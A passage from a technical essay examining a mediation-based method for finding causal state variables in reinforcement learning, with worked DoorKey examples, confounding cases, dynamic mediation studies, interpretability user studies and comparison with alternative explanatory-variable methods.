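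In the door task, the score can mislead when policy b opens the door late. In the earlier worked example, policy a opens the door in 50% of episodes and succeeds in 20%, policy b opens it in 80%, and the score predicts a success rate of 32%. If policy b takes a long detour that leaves only ten steps after the door opens, and policy a can finish just 10% of the episodes it takes over, the combined policy succeeds in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of episodes, less than half as often as policy a alone.

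Pearl's definitions can accommodate this result. If the lost time counts as a path from Π to Y that doesn't go through Z, the indirect effect is still 0.12, the direct effect is −0.15, and the interaction between them is −0.09. The three add up to the total change of −0.12. However, an agent that selected its goals by the indirect effect alone would choose a goal that makes it worse at the task.

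Discounting encourages policy b to open the door quickly, but nothing in its reward encourages it to leave the environment in a good state for the rest of the task. In a more complex task, it might use up fuel that the agent needs later or leave a second key behind. The published DoorKey results show no sign of this problem, since the success rate after Z was about the same under both policies.

If the detector is imprecise, its small errors accumulate over an episode, so policy b could also raise the probability of Z just by taking longer.

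A narrower variable would reduce the ambiguity. "The door was open with at least 30 steps left" is a better indicator of the agent's prospects than "the door was opened". The detector could learn such a variable only if the state included a step counter. Narrower variables are also less like the simple yes-or-no facts that the method was designed to find.

### Why an optimal baseline should leave nothing to find

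Herlau and Larsen state that policy a must be sub-optimal for the agent to find a causal variable. This follows if there is no confounding and the choice of policy affects the return only through Z. As before, y₁ and y₀ are the average returns with and without Z, and p_a and p_b are the probabilities of Z under the two policies.

1. Since the return depends on the policy only through Z, y₁ and y₀ are the same under both policies.
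2. The expected return of policy a is p_a × y₁ + (1 − p_a) × y₀, and that of the combined policy is p_b × y₁ + (1 − p_b) × y₀.
3. The combined policy's return minus policy a's is (y₁ − y₀) × (p_b − p_a), which is the mediation score.
4. The combined policy is itself a way of doing the task. If policy a is optimal, the combined policy can't do better, so the score can't be positive.

This holds for every possible Z. Under an optimal policy a, any variable associated with success is already true at least as often as policy b could make it true. Larsen's informal version of the argument is that an optimal policy already maximizes the probability of the best mediator because the best outcome requires that mediator.

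The derivation also shows that, under these assumptions, a positive score would equal the improvement in return that the agent would get by switching to the combined policy.

### An optimal policy with a positive score

The argument fails if policy a chooses when to make Z true. For example, suppose a maze has two routes to the goal, and Z means "took the left-hand route". Half of the maze's layouts are easy and half are hard.

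| Layout | Success by the left-hand route | Success by the right-hand route | Choice of policy a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.5 | left |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.5 | right |

Policy a always takes the better route, so it is optimal. It succeeds in 70% of episodes overall, 90% of those with Z and 50% of those without, so the outcome gap is 0.4. Policy b learns to go left every time, which raises the probability of Z from 0.5 to 1. The score is the outcome gap times this increase, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

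The method would therefore report a useful and achievable variable, although policy a cannot be improved. An agent that acted on the report and always went left would succeed in 90% of easy layouts and 10% of hard ones, so its overall success rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The true indirect effect is −0.2, as large as the score but with the opposite sign.

Computing a separate gap for each layout again helps only in part. Policy a never goes left in a hard layout, so its experience doesn't show how badly that would turn out. It would have to try the worse route now and then to find out. Even with this information, the agent has to multiply the gap by the rise in probability within each layout and then average the products. In easy layouts the gap is 0.4 and the rise is 0, and in hard layouts the gap is −0.4 and the rise is 1, so the gaps cancel if the agent averages each factor first.

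| How the agent computes the score | Button, confounded by layout | Left-hand route |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all episodes | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Average the gap and the rise over layouts, then multiply | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply within each layout, then average | 0 | −0.20 |
| Actual change in success rate | 0 | −0.20 |

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors prescribe a drug to the patients they expect to benefit, so these patients' results don't show what would happen if everybody took it. Similarly, as training improves policy a, its choices depend more on the circumstances, and the pooled gap becomes a worse guide to the effect of Z.

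Given the derivation's assumptions, the claim about sub-optimal baselines is therefore true of the natural indirect effect, but not of the score an agent might compute. This problem does not arise in DoorKey because the only route to the goal is through the door.

### The bicycle and the notion of cause

Herlau and Larsen concede that the need for an imperfect baseline may look like a flaw, but they defend it with an example. A child learning to ride a bicycle strays from the centre of the lane, hits the curb and falls. "You steered too far to the side" is a relevant explanation only if the child could have steered better. By the same reasoning, a coarse causal model is of no use to an agent with an optimal policy, because none of the agent's decisions need improving.

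They also cite Bertrand Russell's 1913 essay *On the Notion of Cause* for the idea that causation becomes ill-defined once we have a precise description of the physical world. Larsen applies this to reinforcement learning, writing that at the level of single states, it is hard to regard anything as a cause except the actions that lead to the next states.

The bicycle example is a good argument for a method meant to help a learner. People tend to look for causes where things could have gone differently, and a learner has little use for an explanation it can't act on. The example is also consistent with the derivation, in which a positive score is how much policy a can still improve.

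Russell's idea offers less support, because it concerns how finely someone describes the world, not how well an agent acts in it. A DoorKey agent may act optimally without any model of how the grid changes from step to step, and an agent with a perfect model may still act badly. The open door also remains a cause of success for an agent that always opens it, since the agent's success rate would drop to zero if someone glued the door shut. Perfect performance removes the variation that the score needs, because there are no episodes in which the door stays closed.

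### How statisticians measure mediated effects over time

Statisticians face many of the same difficulties when a treatment is repeated daily, although they usually know which mediator they want to study. Ge and colleagues use data from the Intern Health Study, which followed 1,565 medical interns for six months. On a random 75% of days, an app sent an intern a notification, such as advice to take a break. The treatment is the notification, the mediators are step count and hours of sleep, and the outcome is the intern's self-reported mood score. The state, which sums up the past, is the previous mood score.

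A notification can affect today's mood, but it can also affect tomorrow's mood by way of today's. To separate these effects, Ge and colleagues compare the average mood under five schemes, each of which differs from the next in one respect:

1. The notification policy applies every day.
2. It applied until yesterday. The intern gets no notification today but walks and sleeps as if it still applied.
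3. It applied until yesterday, and today nothing remains of it except yesterday's mood.
4. The intern has never had a notification but walked and slept on past days as if the policy had applied.
5. There have never been any notifications or effects of them.

The drops from each scheme to the next are, in order, the immediate direct, immediate mediated, delayed direct and delayed mediated effects. They add up exactly to the total effect because each intermediate scheme is added once and subtracted once. The estimates below compare each of two policies with sending no notifications, with standard errors after ±.

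| Part of the effect on mood | Notifications on a random 75% of days | Notifications depending on mood |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate direct | −0.007 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.006 |
| Immediate, through steps and sleep | 0.000 ± 0.001 | −0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Delayed direct | −0.085 ± 0.034 | 0.077 ± 0.030 |
| Delayed, through steps and sleep | −0.008 ± 0.004 | −0.005 ± 0.005 |
| Total | −0.100 ± 0.041 | 0.090 ± 0.037 |

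Random notifications slightly lowered the interns' mood. Ge and colleagues had expected this, because an earlier analysis of the study had found that notifications harm people who already feel good, as most interns did on most days. Almost all of the effect was delayed, so an analysis of same-day effects would have missed it. Steps and sleep mediated only about 8% of it. The policy that takes mood into account appears to help, but its benefit may be overstated because Ge and colleagues derived it from the same study's data.

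The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- Consistency: the mediators, moods and states that the researchers record are the ones that would follow from the treatments the interns actually received.
- Sequential randomization: given the recorded past, no hidden factor influences both the treatment and what follows, or both the mediator and what follows.
- Positivity: each treatment, and each value of the mediator, remains possible in all the relevant circumstances.

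The study randomized the notifications but not steps or sleep. A night shift could both shorten an intern's sleep and worsen their mood, and the state would not record the shift because it contains only the previous mood score. The estimates of the mediated effects are therefore less reliable than the estimate of the total effect. Herlau and Larsen have the same problem with Z, except that a simulator can record every relevant detail of the state.

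### Why complete records are not enough

Even if the researchers recorded every confounder, they couldn't compute natural effects for past days. Yesterday's notification affects today's mood, which is a confounder because it influences both tonight's sleep and tomorrow's mood. To find the natural effect, the researchers would need to know how the same intern would have felt today both with and without yesterday's notification, but they can observe only one of these moods. They may learn from the data that half of the interns would feel good with the notification and half would feel good without it, but not whether these are the same interns.

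Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the question, following Zheng and van der Laan. They replace the amount this particular intern would have slept under the notification policy with an amount drawn at random from what interns with the same recorded history would sleep under that policy. This requires only one version of each intern's past, so ordinary data suffice.

The difficulty also applies to a choice between two policies for a whole episode. Policies a and b lead the agent to different positions in the grid, and its position affects both whether the door opens and whether the agent succeeds. So the natural indirect effect generally can't be determined, even by an agent that sees the full state at every step. In a simulator, unlike in a hospital, a researcher could get around this by running an episode under policy b, then repeating it under policy a with the same layout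 and random numbers to see what would have happened.

In one of their simulations, Ge and colleagues compared their method for estimating immediate effects with three standard methods that treat each time point as a separate case. All the methods worked when the states were independent of the past. When the policy influenced later states, only the three standard methods gave biased estimates.

*Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to several mediators that may influence one another. Its motivating example is the same study, with heart rate variability as a further mediator. Physical activity may improve sleep, so some of the effect through sleep may also pass through activity. The number of such paths grows faster than exponentially with the number of mediators. Luo and colleagues keep the problem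 manageable by assuming that all the relations are linear, then estimate each mediator's immediate and delayed contribution by regression. They leave out unobserved confounders on the grounds that the treatment is random, but random notifications do not rule out a common cause of sleep and mood.

Neither approach would apply directly to single actions in DoorKey, even with the door as a known mediator. Positivity requires that the mediator could take the same value under different actions, but when the agent stands at the locked door with the key, "toggle" always opens it and every other action leaves it closed. This follows from the rules of the task, so more data or more random behaviour would not change it. A treatment that covers more time, such as a choice between two policies for the next ten steps, could satisfy the condition, since either policy might open the door in that time.

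## What the variable explains about the agent

The causal state variable Z gives information about the task and the agent's behaviour, but none about the computation inside the agent's neural network. An explanation that mentions the door could be about any of these. It could be about the task, because the agent can reach the goal only through the door, or about the behaviour, because the agent often fails by leaving the door closed. It could also be about the computation, where some group of units might respond to the door and change which action the agent takes.

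### The task and the agent's behaviour

In the published DoorKey experiment, no episode without Z earned a reward, which suggests that any agent needs Z to succeed. But the variable the method selects also depends on the baseline policy, policy a. If a different baseline policy already opened the door in nearly every episode, opening the door would score close to zero, and the method would do better to select a later event. Herlau and Larsen accept this dependence. They treat a variable as a cause relative to a policy, as something the agent could do but might not.

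Z shows where an agent's episodes go wrong. Policy b made Z true far more often than policy a did, so policy a's failures weren't all due to impossible layouts. Z doesn't show why policy a leaves the door closed. The agent may never find the key, or it may carry the key without using it.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action. Z can help explain a policy ("it opens the door too rarely") or a sequence ("the door stayed closed this time"), but it can't explain a single action, such as why the agent turned left at step 12.

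### Why Z says nothing about the network

If policy a's network were replaced with a table that lists the same action probabilities for every state, the agent would behave exactly as before. The detector would receive the same training data and the mediation score would not change, even though the agent would compute its actions in a completely different way. Z can't be used to tell the two agents apart because the detector is a separate network that reads the grid, not the units inside policy a.

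Herlau and Larsen write that their method leaves the agent "imbued with the causal knowledge" that Z affects the return. This is true of the system as a whole, which includes the detector, the value functions and policy b. Policy a takes no input from any of them and may have no internal representation of the door.

The combined policy is a partial exception, since the detector decides when policy b hands over to policy a. The sentence "the agent stopped pursuing the door at step 22 because the detector fired" literally describes the mechanism. Saulières classes two-level policies of this kind as understandable by their form, but here only the switch is easy to understand, because the two networks that choose the actions before and after it are opaque.

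### Giving the variable a name

Training produces a detector without a label, so a person has to work out what it responds to. A careful procedure would have four steps:

1. Collect states from many episodes and compare those with high detector values to similar states with low ones.
2. Take a saved state, change one feature, such as closing an open door, and run the detector again.
3. List events with obvious names, record which of them happened in each episode, and correlate each with Z.
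4. Choose between the best candidates by looking at episodes in which one event happened and the other didn't.

Herlau and Larsen published a version of the third step for two events, opening the door and reaching the goal. The following invented figures show why this can't settle the name. Suppose policy a picks up the key in 60% of episodes, opens the door in 50%, enters the second room in 45% and reaches the goal in 20%. The correlation between two yes-or-no events is the probability of both minus the product of their separate probabilities, divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the key and the door this is

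(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (√0.24 × √0.25) ≈ 0.82

| Event | Correlation with Z if Z means "key picked up" | Correlation with Z if Z means "door opened" |
|---|---|---|
| Key picked up | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Door opened | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Second room entered | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Goal reached | 0.41 | 0.50 |

In both columns, Z correlates well with the open door and less well with success, the pattern Herlau and Larsen report. A researcher who checked only those two events could mistake a perfect key detector for a door detector.

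In this example, only the 20 episodes out of 200 in which the agent has the key but never opens the door distinguish the two names. If the agent picked up the key in only 52% of episodes and nearly always used it, the correlation would rise to 0.96 and only 4 episodes in 200 would distinguish them. A slightly unreliable detector could get those 4 wrong by chance.

A researcher with a simulator can produce such episodes with a short script that makes the agent pick up the key and then turn on the spot until time runs out. If the detector stays near 0 throughout, Z does not mean "key picked up". Editing states can help too, but some edits create situations that never occur in play, such as an open door with the key still on the floor. The detector's training data contained no such situations, so its response to them is weaker evidence of what Z records in real episodes.

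Even a name that fits every test episode can make the variable sound more general than it is. People who hear "the door was opened" will expect the variable to work for doors in general, but the detector has learned from one small grid. A fully connected detector built for a 5 × 5 grid can't take a larger one as input. Larsen acknowledges that whether the variable carries over to unfamiliar states still depends on how the detector is built.

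### Explaining a failed episode

Once Z has a name, a person can use it to answer contrastive questions about why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) answers such questions by comparing the causal chain behind what happened with the chain behind the alternative and mentioning only the differences.

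In DoorKey, the agent may succeed in one episode and fail in another with the same layout. If it picked up the key both times, the key doesn't explain the difference. The explanation is that the agent opened the door only in the successful episode.

The published results support the claim that the agent could not have succeeded with the door closed, but not that it would have succeeded if it had opened the door, because 59% of the episodes with Z failed.

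Z also does not explain every failure. In the published figures, 45% of episodes lacked Z and failed, and about 32% (0.55 × 0.59) had Z and failed, so about 42% of failures happened after Z became true. Z has the same value in those episodes as in successful ones, so it cannot distinguish between them. Explaining these failures would require a second variable for something that happens between the door and the goal.

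### Is interpretability a good enough reason?

Larsen lists communication among three abilities that intelligent agents need, along with composing behaviours and ignoring irrelevant detail. If a self-driving car behaves dangerously, for example, people need to be able to find out why. He argues that a causal state can at least serve as an understandable goal that splits a task into parts. In DoorKey, the parts would be "open the door" and "get from the door to the goal". An engineer could then test each part separately and see which needs more training.

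Larsen also expects such variables to be useful to other agents, since they are linked to outcomes and an agent can bring them about. But in his account, two agents can exchange a program only if they use the same language and connect the program's variables to the same things in the world. For example, a detector that reads DoorKey's grid encoding is useless to a robot with a camera. The robot could use the advice "open the door first", but would need its own way of recognizing an open door.

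The draft paper in the same thesis is more reserved. It raises the question of why anyone should prefer a small causal model, such as one linking smoking to cancer, to a detailed model of a patient's history, and the answer given is that "human interpretability is not a sufficient case". The final version, from 2022, omits this sentence but keeps the question, to which Herlau and Larsen say they have no definite answer.

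The two positions are compatible, because a variable can be useful to human readers even if that usefulness doesn't make it better causal knowledge. The draft also gives a partial reason to value the variable that would hold even if nobody read the model. This reason comes from decision-making, since the method selects variables that the agent could still do more to bring about.

Larsen's argument, by contrast, depends on how people respond to explanations. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports a user study, so there is no direct evidence that knowing Z helps anyone understand, predict or correct the agent.

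### What studies with people have measured

The study by Madumal and colleagues shows how one could collect such evidence. They recruited 120 people through a crowd-work platform and showed them an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The explanations came from a causal graph with nine state variables, in which each arrow belongs to one of the agent's four actions. The researchers supplied the arrows, and a program learned the strength of each influence from the agent's experience. An explanation of why the agent didn't build barracks might be that it built a supply depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

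The researchers divided participants evenly into four groups. The first saw only the game. The second also learned which variable an action was likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version that included the individual low-level actions. After five training clips, participants watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

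| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | – |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |

The simpler causal explanations did better than the relevant-variable ones, with a p-value of 0.034. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and the group without explanations barely improved on that. The averages hardly changed when "I don't know" scored nothing, and they then correspond to about 68% correct predictions with causal explanations and 53% without any.

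The extra detail in the fourth group's explanations brought no measurable benefit. With 30 people per group, the study can't show that the extra detail does harm, but the result somewhat supports the idea that a small causal model is enough for a human reader.

Participants also rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones, on five-point scales, for completeness, satisfaction and sufficiency of detail. Their ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the agent did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. A good explanation ought to lower trust in a DoorKey agent that fails three times out of four, so a study of Z should measure whether people's trust matches the agent's success rate.

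In a more recent experiment, described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 participants to diagnose why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee properly. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

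All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the robot at work. For 37 of them, a picture beside each snapshot showed how the world would have had to look for the robot to take the right action. A "reverse world model", a network trained to predict earlier states from later ones, generated these pictures. Singh and colleagues report that the pictures significantly improved understanding, raised satisfaction and trust, and reduced mental effort. However, the other 33 participants received no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether another kind of explanation would have worked as well. The pictures also came close to showing the answer, since a missing object could appear in them.

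The idea behind the pictures is that people who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. Z could also help them do this. Someone who learns from Z that most failures happen before the door opens could leave the door open, then check whether the agent reaches the goal more often.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested causal graphs with experts in MicroRTS, a small strategy game used for research. Experts had chosen the variables in advance, and these were counts of units, such as the number of enemy barracks. The participants found the tool useful for inspecting high-level strategies. The study was exploratory and qualitative, so it shows what the experts thought of the tool but not whether it improved predictions or diagnoses.

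Some evaluations don't involve readers. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its causal method gives 82% more stable explanations and predicts the environment's dynamics almost perfectly. Both properties are desirable, but an explanation can be stable and accurate without telling people anything new.

Zhang and colleagues raise this problem about the kind of graph used in the StarCraft II study. In a strategy game, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base adds little to what viewers can see by watching. Anyone who watches a few episodes of DoorKey will likewise notice that the door matters. A useful study of Z would need a task whose bottleneck isn't obvious. Participants could predict which episodes will fail, with one group given Z, another given a variable from an ordinary classifier and a third given neither.

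### Mediation analysis inside a network

Larsen writes that a neural network's parts are so entangled that one generally can't attribute a behaviour to a specific part. Other researchers have used mediation analysis to attempt exactly this. The treatment is a change to the network's input, the outcome is its output, and the mediator is something inside it, such as a single neuron. The natural indirect effect takes three runs to measure:

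1. Run the network on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on the changed input and record the neuron's value.
3. Run it on the original input again, but force the neuron to the value from the second run.

The indirect effect is the difference between the outputs of the third and first runs. The third run gives the counterfactual outcome, which nobody can observe for a pupil but a researcher can observe for a network, because the network can be run repeatedly on the same input.

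The researcher also sets the mediator instead of waiting for it to take a certain value. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that confusing the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Setting a neuron's value avoids the confounding that can distort the outcome gap in the mediation score.

Vig and colleagues introduced this use of mediation analysis in 2020, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They gave GPT-2, a language model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The treatment replaced "nurse" with a word such as "man". The mediators were neurons and attention heads, which pass information between words. The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

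The same procedure would work on policy a. In an invented example, the agent stands at the door with the key. It toggles with probability 0.60 if the door is closed and 0.05 if it is open, so the total effect of an open door is −0.55. A researcher then shows the network a closed door but forces one hidden unit to its open-door value, and the probability of toggling falls to 0.15. The indirect effect through that unit is −0.45, about four fifths of the total. Because policy a has only one hidden layer, forcing the whole layer would automatically reproduce the full effect, so the informative result is how few units are needed to reproduce it.

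Intervening on an agent's internal units can distinguish agents that have the same Z. Once in the second room, one agent might walk to the goal in response to the open door and another in response to its own position. The two cues almost always occur together, so both agents behave alike in ordinary episodes and have the same Z. Setting the door-sensitive units to the values they take when the door is closed would disrupt only the first agent. Changing the door in the input would also reveal this difference in behaviour, but it wouldn't show which units carry the information.

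Choosing the mediator is as much of a problem inside a network as outside it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, organizes research on network internals by the kind of mediator, from whole layers to single neurons and directions. A direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, can be a better choice than a single neuron because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one feature may be spread over many neurons. But researchers have to find useful directions and work out what they mean, just as they do with Z. Forcing a mediator to take a certain value can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, which makes the result harder to interpret.

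Z could identify an event that decides a 60-step episode, which an internal experiment on a single state doesn't do. The internal experiment could then test how policy a handles that event. If no units in policy a distinguish an open door from a closed one, the agent can't adapt its actions to the door, which may explain its failures. If some units do, and they strongly affect whether the agent toggles the door, the cause is more likely to be earlier in the episode, for example in the search for the key.

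## Other ways to find a few explanatory variables

The criterion used to select a variable partly determines what it means, though examining its detector can show which event it tracks. A variable with a high mediation score tracks something that accompanies success and that an agent could make happen more often. Other criteria would select other facts about the same task. For example, the direction the agent faces matters for nearly every decision in DoorKey because it changes the result of "move forward". Yet "the agent faced north at some point" would probably have a mediation score close to zero, since most agents turn in all directions whether they succeed or fail.

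### Earlier criteria

Some of the first criteria came from research on state abstraction, which groups together states that an agent can treat alike. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes a strict one called exact bisimulation. Two states belong together only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. This keeps so much detail that an agent four steps from the door and an agent five steps away would usually fall into different groups. Looser criteria require only that grouped states have the same best action, or nearly the same values.

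Later methods used other selection criteria. In 2019, Amy Zhang, Zachary Lipton and others proposed learning causal states, which group histories of observations and actions that lead to the same predictions about the future. The option-critic, which failed on DoorKey, selects sub-policies and their stopping points by how much they contribute to the return. A reward machine describes a task as a diagram of stages, in which an event such as picking up the key moves the agent to the next stage and changes what earns reward. In the original version, a person writes the diagram, using the events they consider important.

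### Consistency under random perturbation

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain a policy that has already finished training. They add a small random number to each action just before the agent carries it out. If the policy controls a motor, for example, the motor turns slightly harder or more gently than the policy intended. They run many episodes with such perturbations and then fit a model with only two variables, a learned number Z and the return Y:

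Z = Z₀ + ω(perturbations)

Y = α × Z + noise

Z₀ is the value Z would have without perturbations, and it varies from episode to episode. The function ω gives how much a set of perturbations shifts Z, and α is the strength of Z's effect on the return. The function τ calculates Z from the states and actions of an episode. Unlike the causal state variable, which is either 0 or 1, Z can take any value.

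The training objective, called interventional consistency, compares two distributions of Z and Y for each set of perturbations. The first comes from running perturbed episodes and applying τ to them, and the second comes from shifting Z by ω in the small model. Training adjusts τ, ω and α to make the two distributions agree as closely as possible, averaged over many random sets of perturbations. For example, if α is 2 and ω predicts a shift of 0.5, the distributions agree only if τ averages 0.5 higher in the perturbed episodes and the return averages 1 higher.

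The small model has no direct arrow from the perturbations to Y, so Z must account for their entire effect on the return. Mediation analysis, by contrast, allows a direct effect.

### How perturbation exposes a confounder

When perturbations are chosen at random, as when a coin toss decides between two policies, then over enough episodes any difference in average return between two sets of perturbations is caused by the perturbations.

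The objective also tests Z itself, because the same α has to fit two comparisons: one between episodes that had the same perturbations but happened to end up with different values of Z, and one between sets of perturbations that shift Z by different amounts.

This helps with cases like the earlier button, which does nothing but has a confounded outcome gap of 0.3. Perturbations that only made the agent press the button more often would leave the return unchanged. α would have to be 0.3 to fit the first comparison and 0 to fit the second, so the button can't satisfy the objective. The mediation score takes its outcome gap from the first comparison alone.

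This protection is only partial. The perturbations randomize the agent's actions but not the circumstances of the episode, and Z may include circumstances that no perturbation can change. A perturbation may also affect the return in several ways, for example by both making the agent press a button and wasting its time. Z must then combine these effects and may no longer correspond to any one event.

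### When is the explanation unique?

Kekić and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if a function τ achieves exact consistency for every possible set of perturbations, any other exact solution differs from it only in scale and offset. This matters because a flexible τ might otherwise satisfy the objective in many ways, which would make any one explanation arbitrary.

The proof takes two exact solutions and looks at their difference:

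1. Under any perturbation, α times the average of Z must equal the average return, apart from a constant. Once the scale and starting point are fixed, both solutions must therefore have the same average Z.
2. The difference between them thus averages to zero, wherever the perturbation moves the centre of the system's random noise.
3. For noise of a suitable shape, only a function that is zero everywhere can average to zero in this way.

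The shape of the noise distribution matters because some noise can hide a difference. If the noise is spread evenly over exactly one period of a sine wave, the wave averages to zero wherever the noise is centred. The theorem rules this out by requiring that the Fourier transform of the noise distribution never be zero, which is true of the normal distribution.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact solution exists. Kekić and colleagues construct a family of systems with known exact solutions and test their method on ten random members, each with nine causes and one outcome. The learned functions closely matched the known solutions.

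But the guarantee doesn't cover their reinforcement learning experiments. The theorem requires perturbations of any size to all the states and actions, while the experiments make only small perturbations to the actions. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the perturbations leave out part of the possible range, infinitely many other solutions satisfy the basic objective. To restrict these solutions, they add a penalty that pushes Z towards a normal distribution. In synthetic tests, the penalty helped most when the perturbations were weak compared with the noise.

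The penalty discourages variables like "the door was opened", which split episodes into two groups instead of spreading them along a bell curve. Kekić and colleagues consider distributions with several peaks harder to interpret, whereas Herlau and Larsen look for a variable with exactly two values.

### A lopsided pendulum and a table-tennis robot

In the first reinforcement learning test, the agent must swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Each episode lasts 200 steps. Kekić and colleagues perturbed the first 75 actions and used the total reward over the remaining steps as the outcome.

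They explained two trained policies. Policy A did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. A direct comparison of average rewards from the two starting areas confirmed the bias. An earlier, linear version of the method had missed it, because a linear function can only represent more or less of something as better.

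For policy B, the function ω indicated that turning the motor further in the negative direction would improve the return. The episodes showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full circle to bring it upright again.

The finding about policy B identifies a change in the actions that would help, whereas the finding about policy A concerns the starting position, which the simulator picks at random and the agent doesn't control. Because the choice is random, the comparison between starting positions is still fair, even though the perturbations contributed nothing to it.

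The second test used a simulated robot arm that returns table-tennis balls, with air-powered muscles moving its four joints. The arm did well if it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and badly if it swung forward too early. Balls that went towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net were harder to return. Kekić and colleagues checked this against 400 missed balls, which tended to pass above the racket or on its outer side.

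Both tests are more demanding than a 5 × 5 grid, but they needed a lot of data. For each pendulum policy, Kekić and colleagues ran 100 episodes under each of 100,000 sets of perturbations. That is two billion steps, 2,000 times as many as they used to train the policy.

The resulting variable, Z, is also harder to put into words than "the door was opened". It comes as heat maps that show how much each variable contributes to Z at each time and for each of its values. Z is the sum of these contributions, so it can't directly represent a combination such as "has the key and faces the door".

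Small perturbations also show only the effects of behaviour close to the policy's current behaviour. Kekić and colleagues set the perturbation size at about the point beyond which performance clearly worsened. If a DoorKey agent rarely goes near the key, slight changes to its actions will seldom make it pick up the key and open the door. The method as tested also needs continuous actions. For discrete actions, Kekić and colleagues suggest perturbing the numbers in the policy that determine the action probabilities.

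### What the agent can control

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, look for the parts of the environment that the agent can control separately. Their method ignores the reward and learns from images, without a list of what the images contain. It compares what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing.

They illustrate the idea with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for the colour of its light. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lamp comes on with probability 0.99 if the agent flips the power switch and 0.01 if it does nothing. The colour stays the same with probability 0.98 in both cases. The probability that the lamp comes on and keeps its colour is then 0.99 × 0.98 with the switch and 0.01 × 0.98 without it. The 0.98 cancels out, so the ratio is 99. Since the ratio depends only on whether the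 lamp is on, the agent can identify power as the property this switch controls.

In the full method, a neural network turns each image into a few numbers. Classifiers use these numbers to identify which action produced a given change, based on ratios like the one above. Further training terms ensure the numbers carry enough information to predict what happens next.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the learned numbers match the true controllable variables, apart from their order and units, if several conditions hold. Each variable must have an action that affects it separately, and the image must fully determine the state. Each action must also change at most one learned number. This last condition concerns the result of training rather than the task, and they only conjecture that their classifiers encourage it. The theorem also assumes that the possible states form a continuous,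 connected space, so it doesn't cover a grid of separate squares.

They tested the method on 8 × 8 DoorKey, among other tasks, with 150,000 transitions. For each true variable, they scored how well a single learned number predicted it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). They also scored the best of the other learned numbers, and this second score should ideally be 0.

| Version of the method | Matching number | Best other number |
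|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without the comparison with doing nothing | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Without forward prediction | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs. The match is far from perfect, and the table gives only weak evidence for the central idea. Removing the comparison with doing nothing lowered the first figure by 0.057, about 1.5 standard errors, while removing forward prediction had a much larger effect.

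The method failed to recover the door's vertical position, as expected, because the door stays in one place throughout an episode and no action can move it. But the agent needs to know where the door is to open it. Conversely, if DoorKey contained a lamp with no connection to the door, the method would treat the lamp's colour as just as important as the key.

Controllability is therefore related to the second factor of the mediation score, the rise in the probability of Z, but it covers a much shorter time. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues look for what one action changes in one step. A door that the agent can open only after fetching a key counts as controllable because the "open" action works once the agent is at the door with the key, even if the agent is unlikely to get that far. The mediation score reflects this difficulty because policy b has to learn the whole sequence.

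### What the agent needs to know

Raman and colleagues start from a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the door is open" or "the agent faces left", and choose the few an agent most needs for its decisions. A new policy takes only these concepts as input, which makes its decisions easier for people to follow.

Their criterion uses action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, ideally the best one. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their values for the same action:

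D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

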